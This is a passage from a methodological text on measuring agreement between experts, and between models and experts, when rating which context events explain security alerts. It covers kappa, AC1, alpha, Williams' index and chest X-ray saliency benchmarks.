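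A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose two experts would agree on 80% of yes/no choices if they worked from scratch, and each would match the draft 80% of the time. Suppose also that each accepts the draft without thinking for a random 60% of events and judges the rest properly. Both accept it for 36% of events, where they always agree. For the other 64%, they agree 80% of the time. Unthinking acceptance therefore raises overall agreement from 80% to 87%.

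The prompt chosen to draft the markings for the film reviews had a precision of 0.58 when Mihaila tested it, so about four in ten of the words it marked were not in the reference marking. Careful checkers should have changed many of the draft markings, and the share of words they changed would be more informative than the 0.84.

The 0.46 for HateXplain isn't comparable for another reason. It probably measures agreement on labels, since *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) reports it when describing how workers sorted posts into hateful, offensive and normal. The closest match for highlighted words is Muscato and colleagues' 0.49.

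Readers could easily miss this because the main text of *Learning to Explain* describes the film-review and grammar test sets as independently annotated by two people, and only the appendix explains that the annotators verified a model's output. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report the same three values in *LIME-LLM* and also call the test sets independently labelled.

Approval rates have a similar weakness. Tan and colleagues had four language models propose the point at which an answer first went wrong. People approved more than 86% of the proposals on which at least two models roughly agreed, but they might have chosen different points without seeing the proposals.

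Researchers who need draft ratings to save time can first have both experts rate a random subset from scratch, and calculate agreement only from that subset. They can also plant some obvious errors in the drafts, such as a high score for a software-update check, and count how many each expert catches.

### Rating twice, and adding a third expert

Expert 1 can also rate some alerts a second time, which needs no new recruit and helps explain low agreement between the experts. Suppose the two experts agree closely on 60% of alerts. If expert 1 matches their own earlier ratings on only 62%, the ratings are noisy and replacing expert 2 probably wouldn't help. If expert 1 matches them on 95%, the experts have stable but different views, or they interpret the instructions differently.

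The repeated alerts should be shown again after a few weeks, in a new order and mixed with others, or expert 1 may remember the answers. Lacy and colleagues recommend such a check whenever the work takes a long time. They suggest one after a month if people rate less often than every other day, and after two months even if they rate regularly. Standards can drift, so an expert who has seen 300 harmless downloads may start to rate the next one lower. A high score shows only that expert 1 is consistent, since an expert can misunderstand the task in the same way both times.

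A third expert makes it easier to find the source of a disagreement. If two experts agree on 60% of alerts, researchers can't tell from that figure whose ratings are unusual. If experts 1 and 3 agree on 85% of alerts, while expert 2 agrees with each of them on about 60%, the researchers know to ask about expert 2's ratings first, although expert 2 may still be right. Lacy and colleagues consider three or more raters better than two for this reason.

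Three experts can also vote, but they won't always reach a majority. Three workers labelled each of the 20,148 posts in HateXplain, and all three chose different labels for 919 posts, which Mathew and colleagues left out of their analysis. Voting on each event separately can also create an explanation that no expert gave. If one expert marks the download and the certificate, another the certificate and the DNS server, and the third the download and the DNS server, the majority vote marks all three. Muscato and colleagues object to majority votes because they erase reasonable disagreement, and prefer graded scores that preserve it. In this example, each event would score 0.67 because two of the three experts marked it.

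Adding a third expert may also be more useful than adding more alerts. The intervals in the table above account for chance in which alerts were chosen, but not in which experts were chosen. Having two experts rate 1,000 alerts gives a precise estimate of how much those two agree, but a different pair from the same centre might agree much more or much less.

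## Calculating agreement between experts beyond chance

When most context events are irrelevant, two experts who each mark few events as relevant will agree on most events, even if they never mark the same one. Agreement coefficients correct for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected if the experts' ratings were unrelated.

### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two experts have marked each of 600 context events as relevant or not, for example ten events in each of 60 alerts:

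| | Expert 2: relevant | Expert 2: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1: relevant | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Expert 1: not relevant | 20 | 520 | 540 |
| Total | 60 | 540 | 600 |

They agree on 40 + 520 = 560 events, so raw agreement is 93%. Each expert marked 10% of the events. If their markings were unrelated, both would mark 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the events and both would leave out 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so they would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over this figure that the experts achieved:

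κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The experts agreed 11.3 percentage points more often than expected by chance, out of a possible 18, so kappa is 0.63.

"Chance" agreement here means the agreement we would expect if each expert marked the same number of events as they actually did, but their choices were independent of each other. The formula doesn't assume that either expert guessed.

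### When relevant events are rare

In every row of the next table, the experts have 40 disagreements, split evenly between them, and 93% raw agreement. Only the number of events they both mark changes. The last column gives AC1, an alternative to kappa.

| Both mark | Only one marks | Neither marks | Expected agreement (kappa) | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | 40 | 280 | 50% | 0.87 | 0.87 |
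| 130 | 40 | 430 | 62.5% | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 40 | 520 | 82% | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 40 | 550 | 90.5% | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 40 | 560 | 93.6% | −0.03 | 0.93 |

Kappa falls from 0.87 to below 0 as relevant events become rarer. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* shows the same effect in two examples where two rheumatologists judge 46 radiographs for signs that a disease has progressed. They agree on 38 of the 46 in both examples, but kappa is 0.63 when they see progression in 37% of the radiographs and only about 0.45 when they see it in 80%.

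Statisticians disagree about whether this is a fault. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, thinks it is, and credits Cicchetti and Feinstein with describing the paradox in 1990. In Gwet's example, two raters judge whether each of 125 people has some trait. Both say yes for 118 people, and they disagree on the other seven. Raw agreement is 94.4%, but Scott's pi is −0.03. Scott's pi is closely related to kappa and averages the two raters' rates before calculating expected agreement.

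Gwet argues that raters agree by chance only when at least one of them guesses, and that they guess on only some of the cases. Kappa's expected agreement treats every case as if it could have been a guess. AC1 replaces it with an estimate of how often guessing produced a match. Someone who guesses between yes and no says yes about half the time, so very lopsided ratings suggest that there was little guessing. If p is the average share of cases that the raters mark "yes", Gwet estimates the amount of guessing as 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when p is 50% and close to 0 when p is near 0 or 100%. A guess matches the other rating half the time, so expected agreement is

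pₑ = ½ × 4p(1 − p) = 2p(1 − p)

For the 600 events, p is 10%, so AC1's expected agreement is 18%, compared with 82% for kappa. AC1 is therefore (0.933 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.92. As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out, AC1's expected agreement can never exceed 50%.

Gwet also ran simulations in which 95% of cases had the trait and each rater guessed 5% of the time. Kappa was 32% to 39% below the true reliability on average, while AC1 was within 1% of it. But the simulated raters were always right when they weren't guessing, and Gwet based the definition of true reliability on that assumption. Two security experts can disagree about an event even when both are quite sure, and an expert who is unsure probably leaves the event unmarked instead of guessing.

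The last row of the table is a strong argument for kappa. The two experts marked 20 events each and never chose the same one, yet AC1 is 0.93. In Gwet's own example, the raters said "no" seven times between them, also never about the same person. If the goal is to find the few cases that stand out, a coefficient near zero fairly describes this lack of overlap.

Kappa also changes little when contexts are padded with events that neither expert marks, which matters for alerts. Suppose the researchers double the length of every context, adding 600 such events in total. Raw agreement rises from 93% to 97%, but kappa rises only from 0.63 to 0.65. The rarity of marked events therefore doesn't by itself lower kappa much. Kappa falls sharply in the table because the experts share fewer and fewer markings while disagreeing on as many events as before.

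Kappa becomes unstable when there are few markings. In the row with ten shared markings, turning five of the 40 disagreements into shared markings would raise kappa from 0.30 to 0.43, although only five of the 600 judgements would change.

For relevance ratings, kappa is the better choice of the two, but researchers should publish the four counts with it. Readers can then calculate how often the experts agree about relevant events, which is 2 × 40 / (60 + 60) = 67% in the main example. This is the F1 score with one expert in place of the model. The agreement falls to 33% with ten shared markings and to 0% with none. For irrelevant events, the same calculation gives 96% in the main example, so nearly all the uncertainty is about the relevant events.

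### The intraclass correlation for graded ratings

This form of kappa treats 0.5 and 1 as different categories, so a small disagreement counts as much as a large one. Weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements less. The quadratic version weights each disagreement by the square of the difference, so a gap of 1 counts four times as much as a gap of 0.5.

Another option is the intraclass correlation, which divides the variation in the ratings by its source:

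ICC = variance between events / (variance between events + variance between experts + leftover variance)

The intraclass correlation is close to 1 when ratings differ mainly because the events differ, and close to 0 when they differ mainly because of who gave them or for no visible reason. *Estimating rater agreement in 2x2 tables* (1993) shows that, for yes/no ratings, both kappa and Scott's pi are also intraclass correlations under particular statistical models.

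In the invented alert, expert 1's ratings are (0, 1, 0.5, 0, 0) and expert 2's are (0, 1, 1, 0, 0). The estimated variances are 0.225 between events, 0 between experts, and 0.025 left over, so the intraclass correlation is 0.225 / 0.25 = 0.90. The estimated variance between experts is 0 because expert 2's average is only slightly higher, by no more than the leftover variation would produce.

Software offers several versions of this coefficient. The "agreement" version uses the formula above, while the "consistency" version leaves out the variance between experts. For example, if expert 1 rates five events 0, 0.7, 0.4, 0 and 0, and expert 2 rates each one 0.3 higher, consistency is a perfect 1 but agreement is 0.69. Consistency is enough if researchers will use only the order of the events. They need agreement if they will use the ratings themselves or turn them into shares, because adding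 0.3 to every rating gives the three irrelevant events a sizeable share of the relevance.

The intraclass correlation also has a version of the prevalence problem. If nearly all the events have similar ratings, there is little variance between events, and small differences between experts will produce a low coefficient. The intraclass correlation also pools events from all alerts and treats each one separately, which ignores that an expert's ratings for one alert form a single judgement about what happened.

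### Krippendorff's alpha for whole relevance vectors

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For yes/no markings, a disagreement counts as 1 and a match as 0. Alpha for the 600 events is 0.63, the same as kappa. Alpha can be used with more than two experts and with missing ratings.

Alpha is useful here because the disagreement can be any measure of distance between two answers, including the distance between two relevance vectors. Dₒ is then the average distance between the experts' vectors for the same alert. Dₑ is the average distance between vectors for different alerts, such as expert 1's ratings of one alert and expert 2's ratings of another. If Dₒ is 0.25 and Dₑ is 0.60, alpha is 1 − 0.25/0.60, or about 0.58, which means the average distance is about 58% smaller for the same alert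 than for different alerts.

In *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022) tested this form of alpha on seven kinds of data, including translations, boxes drawn on images and ranked lists. They point out that the distance must also be able to compare answers to different items. This is awkward for alerts because two alerts rarely have the same context events.

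Giving each vector an entry for every event type in the data, with 0 for absent types, makes different alerts comparable but inflates alpha, because two alerts with no event types in common get the largest possible distance however the experts rated them. In the invented example, if expert 2 gave all five events the same score, the cosine similarity with expert 1 would be 0.60, a distance of 0.40. If this is typical and mismatched alerts, which share few event types, have an average distance of 0.90, alpha would be 1 − 0.40/0.90 = 0.56, even though expert 2 did not distinguish between any of the events. A fairer Dₑ compares expert 1's ratings for an alert with the ratings expert 2 gave the same event types in other alerts, as in the shuffled baseline for similarity.

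Braylan and colleagues also say that a distance should be 0 only for identical answers. One minus the cosine can be 0 for different ratings, because cosine ignores their overall level. Researchers who care about that level can use the average absolute difference between ratings. Half the L1 distance is a good choice for ratings already converted to shares.

The choice of distance has a large effect on alpha. For the same set of translations, Braylan and colleagues got an alpha of 0.17 with one distance and 0.45 with another. In the data most similar to relevance ratings, workers scored 100 headlines from 0 to 100 for six emotions, so each answer was a list of six numbers. Alpha was 0.13 when only exact matches counted as agreement and 0.21 when the distance reflected how far apart the numbers were.

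Average distances also don't show how much the individual distances overlap. Braylan and colleagues constructed two datasets that both have an alpha of 0.33. In one, distances between annotations of the same item are nearly all smaller than distances between annotations of different items, while in the other the two sets of distances largely overlap. They propose a second coefficient, sigma, the share of same-item distances that are smaller than about 95% of the different-item distances. Sigma is 0.98 for the first dataset and 0.26 for the second.

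Sigma is easier to interpret than alpha, but it may not suit alerts. It was only 0.16 for the emotion scores. Braylan and colleagues think this underestimates agreement, because scores for different headlines were often similar too. Relevance vectors with few entries, most of them 0, are likely to have the same problem. Plotting the two sets of distances side by side avoids it.

### A case of high agreement and a coefficient near zero

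The disagreement over chance correction affects how to interpret *GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026), a recent study of explanations. *GRAFT* examines graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them, such as citations between papers. Its method finds which inputs a network relies on for each category, and a language model then turns the result into a short description of the category. Graduate students and collaborators rated 34 of these descriptions from 1 to 5 on accuracy and usefulness for auditing, and 13 of them also on specificity and completeness.

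Pairs of raters were within one point in 86.9% of comparisons, but quadratic-weighted kappa averaged 0.080 and alpha averaged 0.055. Sahoo and Mishra attribute the low coefficients to a ceiling effect. About 93% of ratings were a 4 or a 5, which they argue inflates the correction for chance. In their view, the coefficients are low because the descriptions are good, and they take the 86.9% as confirmation that the raters were "well-calibrated to the same region of the scale".

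If we draw two ratings at random from the whole pool, regardless of which descriptions they belong to, the chance that both are a 4 or a 5 is 0.93 × 0.93 = 86.5%. Any such pair is within one point, and other pairs, such as 3 and 4, would raise the total slightly. Random pairs would therefore agree within one point about as often as the experts' ratings of the same description.

This is only an approximation. The 86.9% is an average over four questions, with results from 68% for specificity to 92% for accuracy, and Sahoo and Mishra left out raters who gave every description the same score on a question. Still, the within-one-point rate is not evidence that the raters could tell a better description from a worse one, because when nearly all ratings are 4 or 5, almost any two will be within one point of each other.

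The ceiling doesn't force the coefficients to zero either. Sahoo and Mishra say that two raters would choose the same score by chance more than half the time, and that this leaves little room for improvement. But if chance agreement were 50%, raters who gave the same score 90% of the time would have an unweighted kappa of 0.8.

Sahoo and Mishra are right that the two kinds of measure assess different things, and they note that kappa and alpha depend on whether raters discriminate between descriptions. The raters may well have thought all 34 descriptions were good, but they may also have been lenient, and these data can't separate the two explanations. It would have helped to include some deliberately bad descriptions, such as ones based on shuffled inputs. If raters had given those a 1 or a 2, the coefficients would have risen and the high scores would be better evidence of quality. They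 list the lack of such controls as a limitation.

Counting "close" matches can also overstate how well experts agree on alerts. If two experts' ratings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 on 60% of alerts, but ratings from mismatched alerts reach 0.9 in 45% of cases, the improvement over chance is (0.60 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45), or 0.27.

### Where the usual cut-offs come from

Researchers often compare their coefficient with a published scale. The best known is by Landis and Koch, who called values up to 0.20 slight agreement, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these limits were arbitrary but recommended them as a guideline.

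Krippendorff's limits are stricter. Researchers commonly treat 0.80 as good and 0.667 to 0.80 as tolerable, and Krippendorff described 0.667 as the "lowest conceivable limit". Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.80 to a remark Krippendorff made in 1980 about content analysis. In that field, correlations between two hand-coded variables tended not to be statistically significant when reliability was below 0.80. Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, recommended kappa to computational linguists and assumed that the same rule of thumb would work. Reidsma and Carletta argue that the rule is largely irrelevant to how computational linguists use their data.

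A kappa of 0.63 is therefore "substantial" by one standard and below the lowest conceivable limit by the other. The scales also don't carry over between coefficients. AC1 for the same 600 events is 0.92, which would be "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale, but *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that their labels don't apply to AC1 and that AC1 and kappa values aren't comparable. A fixed cut-off makes even less sense for whole relevance vectors, because alpha depends so much on the choice of distance. According to Braylan and colleagues, Krippendorff didn't expect the guidelines to extend to data as complex as translations.

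It is more sensible to set a minimum level of agreement before the study, based on how the ratings will be used. A security operations centre that plans to hide events from its analysts because experts rated them irrelevant needs high agreement. A developer who wants to catch gross errors in a model can accept much lower agreement.

### Random and systematic disagreement

Krippendorff's remark about 0.80 applies only if the disagreement is random, a condition people often forget. Reidsma and Carletta used a simulation to show why this condition matters. They created 3,000 cases, each with one of five known correct labels, then corrupted the labels to imitate a human coder who makes mistakes. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted cases and tested it on the remaining 1,000, once against the corrupted labels and once against the correct ones. They repeated this for 200 levels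 of error, covering kappas from 0 to 1.

When the coder's mistakes were random, the network did better against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones. Random mistakes have no pattern to learn, so the network mostly didn't learn them, even at very low kappas. Testing against the corrupted labels therefore underestimated the network's accuracy, because it counted correct predictions as errors where the coder was wrong.

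The other imaginary coder used the rarest label too often. The network learned to do the same, and because the test labels contained the same error, its score was too high. If the real pattern in the data was very strong, this happened only at kappas below about 0.55. With a moderate or strong pattern, it also happened at kappas that researchers usually tolerate, and with a weak pattern it could happen above 0.80.

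DeepCASE doesn't learn from relevance ratings, so it can't pick up an expert's habits from them. But a habit that the expert and the model happen to share affects the comparison in much the same way. Suppose 100 alerts each have a program download in their context, but the download is the one relevant event in only 50. Model A always chooses the download, so it is right 50 times. Model B chooses the right event in 80% of the alerts where the download is relevant and in 80% of those where it isn't. The expert gets 25 alerts wrong.

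If these mistakes are spread at random, and neither model happens to make the same ones, model B matches the expert 60 times and model A about 38 times. Both scores are too low, but the better model still ranks higher. Now suppose all 25 mistakes come from the expert's habit of marking the download when another event was relevant. Model B still matches 60 times, but model A now matches 75 times, which reverses the ranking. A second expert with the same habit would agree with the first on every alert, so no agreement coefficient could reveal the problem.

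If the second expert doesn't share the habit, it can be detected from the disagreements but not from kappa. In the table of 600 events, each expert marked 20 events that the other did not. If expert 1 had marked all 40 disputed events and expert 2 none, kappa would still be 0.63. Researchers should therefore check which expert marked each disputed event. With 40 independent disagreements, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 12 would occur only about 2% of the time by chance. The evidence is weaker when most of the disagreements come from a few incidents.

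Reidsma and Carletta suggest taking only the items on which two coders disagree and testing whether one coder's labels are related to the other's. This can't work for yes/no markings, because on a disputed event one expert's yes always goes with the other's no. With more than two rating levels, the test has to account for this subset excluding identical ratings. For alerts, counting the disagreements by event type is simpler. If self-signed certificates account for 15 of the 40 disagreements and expert 2 rated them higher every time, the experts have different views about certificates, and the researchers can ask why.

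### What to report

Researchers should define the coefficient in full, including its version, the distance it uses and how they calculated the expected disagreement. They should also report an interval that accounts for the similarity of alerts from the same incident. The bootstrap is a practical way to get one. If the sample contains ten incidents, the computer draws ten at random with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the alerts from each drawn incident together, calculates the coefficient and repeats this perhaps 2,000 times. The interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the results. The mismatched alerts paired to calculate the expected disagreement should come from different incidents, because near-identical alerts would make it too small.

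An invented case shows how wide such an interval can be. Suppose ten incidents have the same number of alerts each, and the average distance between the experts is 0.15 in eight incidents and 0.65 in the other two. The overall average is then 0.25, and with an expected distance of 0.60, alpha is 0.58 again. Nearly all bootstrap draws contain between zero and five high-distance incidents, counting repeats. If the expected distance stays at 0.60, the average distance across these draws ranges from 0.15 to 0.40, and alpha from 0.75 down to 0.33. On Landis and Koch's scale, this range runs from "fair" to "substantial". With so few incidents, even this interval is rough and probably too narrow.

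Researchers should plot the distances for each alert as well as reporting alpha, because an alpha of 0.58 alone doesn't show that two incidents cause most of the disagreement. The plot should include the distances for mismatched alerts on the same axes. Here, the experts are further apart on those two incidents than on the average pair of mismatched alerts.

Someone should then read the alerts with the largest distances, from different incidents where possible, and record whether the experts differed because of a slip, a gap in the instructions or different theories of the attack. These notes belong in the published results, because anyone using the ratings needs to know which kinds of alert they are unreliable for.

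## Judging the model against the experts' own disagreement

A cosine similarity of 0.75 between a model and an expert is hard to judge without knowing how closely experts agree with each other. That agreement between experts is the human benchmark. The model falls well short of it if two experts reach 0.95 with each other, but exceeds it if they reach only 0.70.

The model's agreement with the experts can be compared with the experts' agreement with each other only if both are calculated using the same measure. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) compared heat maps from image classifiers with records of where radiologists looked on chest X-rays. On one measure, the best heat maps matched the radiologists' gaze about as well as the radiologists matched each other, but on others the radiologists matched each other much more closely.

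Both figures should also come from the same alerts. If expert 2 rated only a sample, the researchers should calculate the model's similarity on that sample too, because the remaining alerts may be easier or harder.

### Williams' index

Williams' index divides the model's average agreement with the experts by the experts' average agreement with each other. For the invented alert, the cosine between model and expert is 0.87 for expert 1 and 0.75 for expert 2, and the experts reach 0.95 with each other:

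((0.87 + 0.75) / 2) / 0.95 = 0.85

An index of 1 means the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other. With three or more experts, the denominator is the average agreement over all pairs of experts.

The index has the same weaknesses as the similarity measure used to compute it. For the same alert, it is 0.85 with cosine, 0.72 with overlap of shares, and 0.42 with Spearman's correlation. Chance agreement also inflates it. An explanation that scored all events equally would have cosines of 0.60 and 0.63 with the two experts and get an index of 0.65. Subtracting the average of those two cosines from the numerator and denominator lowers the model's index from 0.85 to 0.58. The model's agreement with the experts is therefore a bit more than halfway between that of an uninformative explanation and that of a second expert.

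A model can have an index above 1 without being better than the experts. Suppose a model gave the average of the two experts' ratings, (0, 1, 0.75, 0, 0). Its cosine would be 0.98 with expert 1 and 0.99 with expert 2, for an index of 1.04. The index would be this high because the model's ratings lie between the experts' ratings, and this would be true even if both experts were wrong.

With many alerts, researchers should average the model-expert similarities and the expert-expert similarities separately, then divide the first average by the second. If they instead calculate an index for each alert and average those, a few alerts on which the experts disagree can dominate the result. For example, an alert with a cosine of 0.1 between the experts and 0.5 between the model and each expert has an index of 5.

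### Correcting for unreliable ratings

Another approach is to estimate how well the model would match ratings that contained no random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in the ratings that reflects real differences between events. If two equally good experts make independent errors, the correlation between their ratings estimates it. The corrected correlation is then

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √reliability

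If the model's correlation with an expert is 0.6 and the reliability is 0.7, we would expect a correlation of 0.6 / √0.7 = 0.72 between the model and the average of a very large number of similar experts.

The formula uses the square root because only one side of the comparison contains an expert's errors. Between two experts, both sets of errors weaken the correlation, each by a factor of √0.7, which gives 0.7. A model that reproduced the error-free ratings perfectly would still have a correlation of only √0.7, or about 0.84, with any one expert. This is higher than the experts' correlation with each other, so their correlation is not an upper limit for the model.

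Systems do exceed it in practice. *CheXseg* (2021) describes a system that outlines signs of disease on chest X-rays. Its outlines overlapped with the reference outlines more than radiologists' did for three findings, by 156% for atelectasis (a collapsed part of a lung), 70% for airspace opacity and 30% for fluid around the lungs. It did worse than the radiologists on the rest. The system learned partly from expert outlines, so it may have learned drawing conventions that the radiologists in the comparison didn't follow.

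The correction relies on the strong assumption that the experts' errors are random and unrelated both to each other and to the model's scores. If both experts overrate downloads, the formula counts their shared error as part of the true rating. If the model overrates downloads too, the observed 0.6 is already too high, and the correction raises it further.

The reliability estimate also has to come from similar alerts and be reasonably precise. A reliability of 0.5 would correct the same 0.6 to 0.85, while 0.9 would correct it to 0.63. If the reliability were below 0.36, the corrected correlation would exceed 1, which is impossible, so the estimate or one of the assumptions must be wrong. The formula is for correlations, so it doesn't work for cosine similarity.

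Researchers should therefore report the uncorrected figure as the main result. The corrected figure helps estimate how much of the mismatch random errors could explain.

### The alternative annotator test

Neither calculation includes a rule for deciding whether the model is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose such a rule for large language models that label data in place of people. It works for relevance vectors too, because researchers can choose the measure of similarity. The steps are:

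1. Leave out one expert.
2. For each case, calculate how well the model matches the remaining experts, and how well the left-out expert matches them.
3. Count the share of cases in which the model does at least as well as the left-out expert, and the share in which the expert does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly larger than the expert's share minus a margin. The margin is an allowance for the model being cheaper.
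5. Repeat this for every expert, and correct for having run several tests.
6. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the experts.

Suppose a third expert rates the invented alert and considers only the download relevant, which gives the vector (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). The average cosines with the remaining two experts are:

| Left out | Left-out expert | Model | Closer to the other two |
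|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.92 | 0.82 | Expert 1 |
| Expert 2 | 0.83 | 0.88 | Model |
| Expert 3 | 0.80 | 0.81 | Model |

The model does better than two of the three experts, even though it gave its second-highest score to the DNS server, which all three considered irrelevant. Experts 2 and 3 hold opposite views on the certificate, which lowers both their scores. The test also does not account for the size of the difference, so the model's lead of 0.01 over expert 3 counts as much as expert 1's lead of 0.10 over the model.

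Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three raters. The test can run with two, but then there is no consensus to compare the model with. They found that 50 to 100 cases are usually enough, and the standard version of the test needs at least 30. Sixty alerts from only ten incidents wouldn't really meet that minimum.

They suggest a margin of 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. A margin of 0.2 is generous. Suppose each expert does at least as well as the model on 65% of alerts, and the model does at least as well as each expert on 55%. The model would fail the test with 100 independent alerts but pass with 400, even though it loses to every expert more often than it wins. Passing therefore means that the model is not much worse than an expert, and readers need to know the margin to interpret the result.

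The experiments covered six language models and ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed. Without examples in the prompt, no model passed on two of the datasets, both rated by experts. Nearly every model passed with a margin above 0.3 and failed with one below 0.05. Results also differed within a dataset. On pictures of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape. For alerts, it would make sense to run the test separately for each kind of attack.

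Chance agreement is a problem here too. In one dataset, experts rated how consistent summaries were with the original text and gave 89% of them the top score of 5. Mistral-v3, the only model that passed, gave similarly lopsided scores. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always answered 5 would pass, and suggest giving more weight to cases with rare answers. With alerts, an explanation that always picked the program download might also pass. Researchers can check for this by running the test on ratings shuffled across alerts. If the shuffled ratings pass, the real model's pass is very little evidence that it agrees with the experts beyond chance.

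If only one senior expert is available, the test can show whether the model or a junior analyst comes closer to that expert's ratings. Choosing weak juniors makes the model look better, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to describe the raters and publish their ratings.

The original test also requires the same people to rate every case, which is difficult in a security operations centre where analysts work in shifts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It needs at least three ratings per case, but these can come from any raters. The test replaces one randomly chosen rating per case with the model's and checks whether agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, drops by more than a set margin. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by up to 10%. If the experts' alpha is 0.70, their disagreement is 0.30, so the margin is 0.03 and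 alpha may fall to about 0.67.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 language models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations. This rose to 95 with each model's best prompting method. They recommend the test only if alpha among the human raters is at least 0.2, because otherwise the raters have too little in common for the model to preserve.

### Heat maps and radiologists

The best-known comparison of explanations with a human benchmark is *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, published in 2022 by Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues. They wanted to find out how reliably seven common heat-map methods locate disease, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*.

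*Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) describes how radiologists created the reference by outlining ten kinds of finding on X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Three other radiologists then marked the same findings, and the researchers scored their marks against the reference in the same way as the heat maps. One score, the hit rate, was the share of findings for which the most representative point fell inside the reference outline. The human benchmark therefore doesn't depend on a single pair of experts, and neither the model nor the benchmark radiologists helped to draw the reference.

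Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that all seven methods did worse than the radiologists. Other researchers have since reused the benchmark, in *Beyond Diagnosis* for language models that can process images and in *MedicalPatchNet* for a classifier that judges X-rays patch by patch.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), a follow-up study, tested Grad-CAM, a widely used heat-map method, on two classifiers. On the 520 findings with a radiologist benchmark, the hit rate was 0.575 for one classifier and 0.381 for the other, compared with 0.888 for the radiologists. The 95% interval was roughly 0.53 to 0.62 for the better classifier and 0.86 to 0.92 for the radiologists, so chance can't explain the difference.

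The same study shows why the model and the experts have to be compared on the same cases. Across all 827 annotated findings from Stanford, the better classifier's hit rate was 0.541 instead of 0.575. On X-rays from two Vietnamese hospitals, it was only 0.327. Those X-rays had no radiologist benchmark, so the lower rate could mean that the heat maps were worse or that the findings were harder for anyone to locate.

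*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) added a baseline for position. Qiu drew a box around the area each heat map highlighted, then moved the same-sized box elsewhere, including to the centre of the image. On Saporta and colleagues' data, two common methods beat the best of these misplaced boxes for only two of eight findings. The three radiologists beat the best misplaced versions of their own boxes for between four and seven. A human benchmark and a chance baseline are therefore most useful together, because they show where the model falls between guessing and expert performance.

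### When the model and the experts agree equally well

Equal agreement is harder to interpret than a clear gap. Teuwen and colleagues found roughly equal agreement for DeepCASE and concluded little from it about the quality of the explanations. The model may be as good as an expert at identifying relevant events, or the ratings may be so noisy that a good model and a bad one would get about the same score. It is also possible that everyone agrees on the easy alerts, while on the hard ones the experts disagree with each other and the model disagrees with both.

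The overall average can be the same in all three situations. The table below shows invented results for 60 easy and 40 hard alerts. In each situation, the average similarity is 0.75, both between the experts and between the model and the experts. The last column gives the baseline from ratings shuffled across alerts.

| Situation | Alerts | Two experts | Model and experts | Shuffled ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
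| Model as good as an expert | Easy | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| | Hard | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Ratings too noisy | Easy | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| | Hard | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Agreement on easy alerts only | Easy | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| | Hard | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

If the ratings are too noisy, the experts will agree with each other barely more than shuffled ratings would on any kind of alert. Low agreement alone doesn't prove the ratings are noisy, though. *CheXseg* matched the reference outlines of atelectasis much better than the radiologists did, which would be very unlikely if those outlines were random. Having both experts rate some alerts again would show whether the low agreement comes from noise or a stable difference of opinion. If their opinions differ, the next check is whether the model's explanations consistently match one expert's ratings better than the other's.

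If agreement is limited to easy alerts, both the experts and the model score at the shuffled baseline on the hard ones, and averages depend mostly on how many easy alerts the data contain. The X-ray scores had a similar problem. An enlarged heart is a big target that is always in about the same place, and Qiu found that a box in a fixed position got a perfect score for it. Excluding enlarged hearts lowered one heat-map method's average score from 0.49 to 0.42.

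Researchers shouldn't use the two experts' agreement to decide which alerts are easy. Doing so guarantees that the experts will agree on the easy alerts and disagree on the hard ones, and makes the comparison with the model unfair in both groups. They could instead sort alerts by the number of event types in the context, or ask a third expert to judge the difficulty beforehand.

The claim that a model is "as good as an expert" is strongest when the model matches the experts on hard alerts and both score well above the baseline. Even then, the model may only have learned to imitate a particular group of experts. *Confidence-Aware Severity Assessment of Lung Disease from Chest X-Rays* compared a model's severity ratings with the median rating of five radiologists. The model's agreement coefficient was 0.80, compared with 0.78 for a sixth radiologist and 0.72 and 0.73 for two trainees. But the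 model had trained on 1,000 other X-rays from the same collection, so it may have learned that panel's habits, while the three human readers relied on their own judgement.

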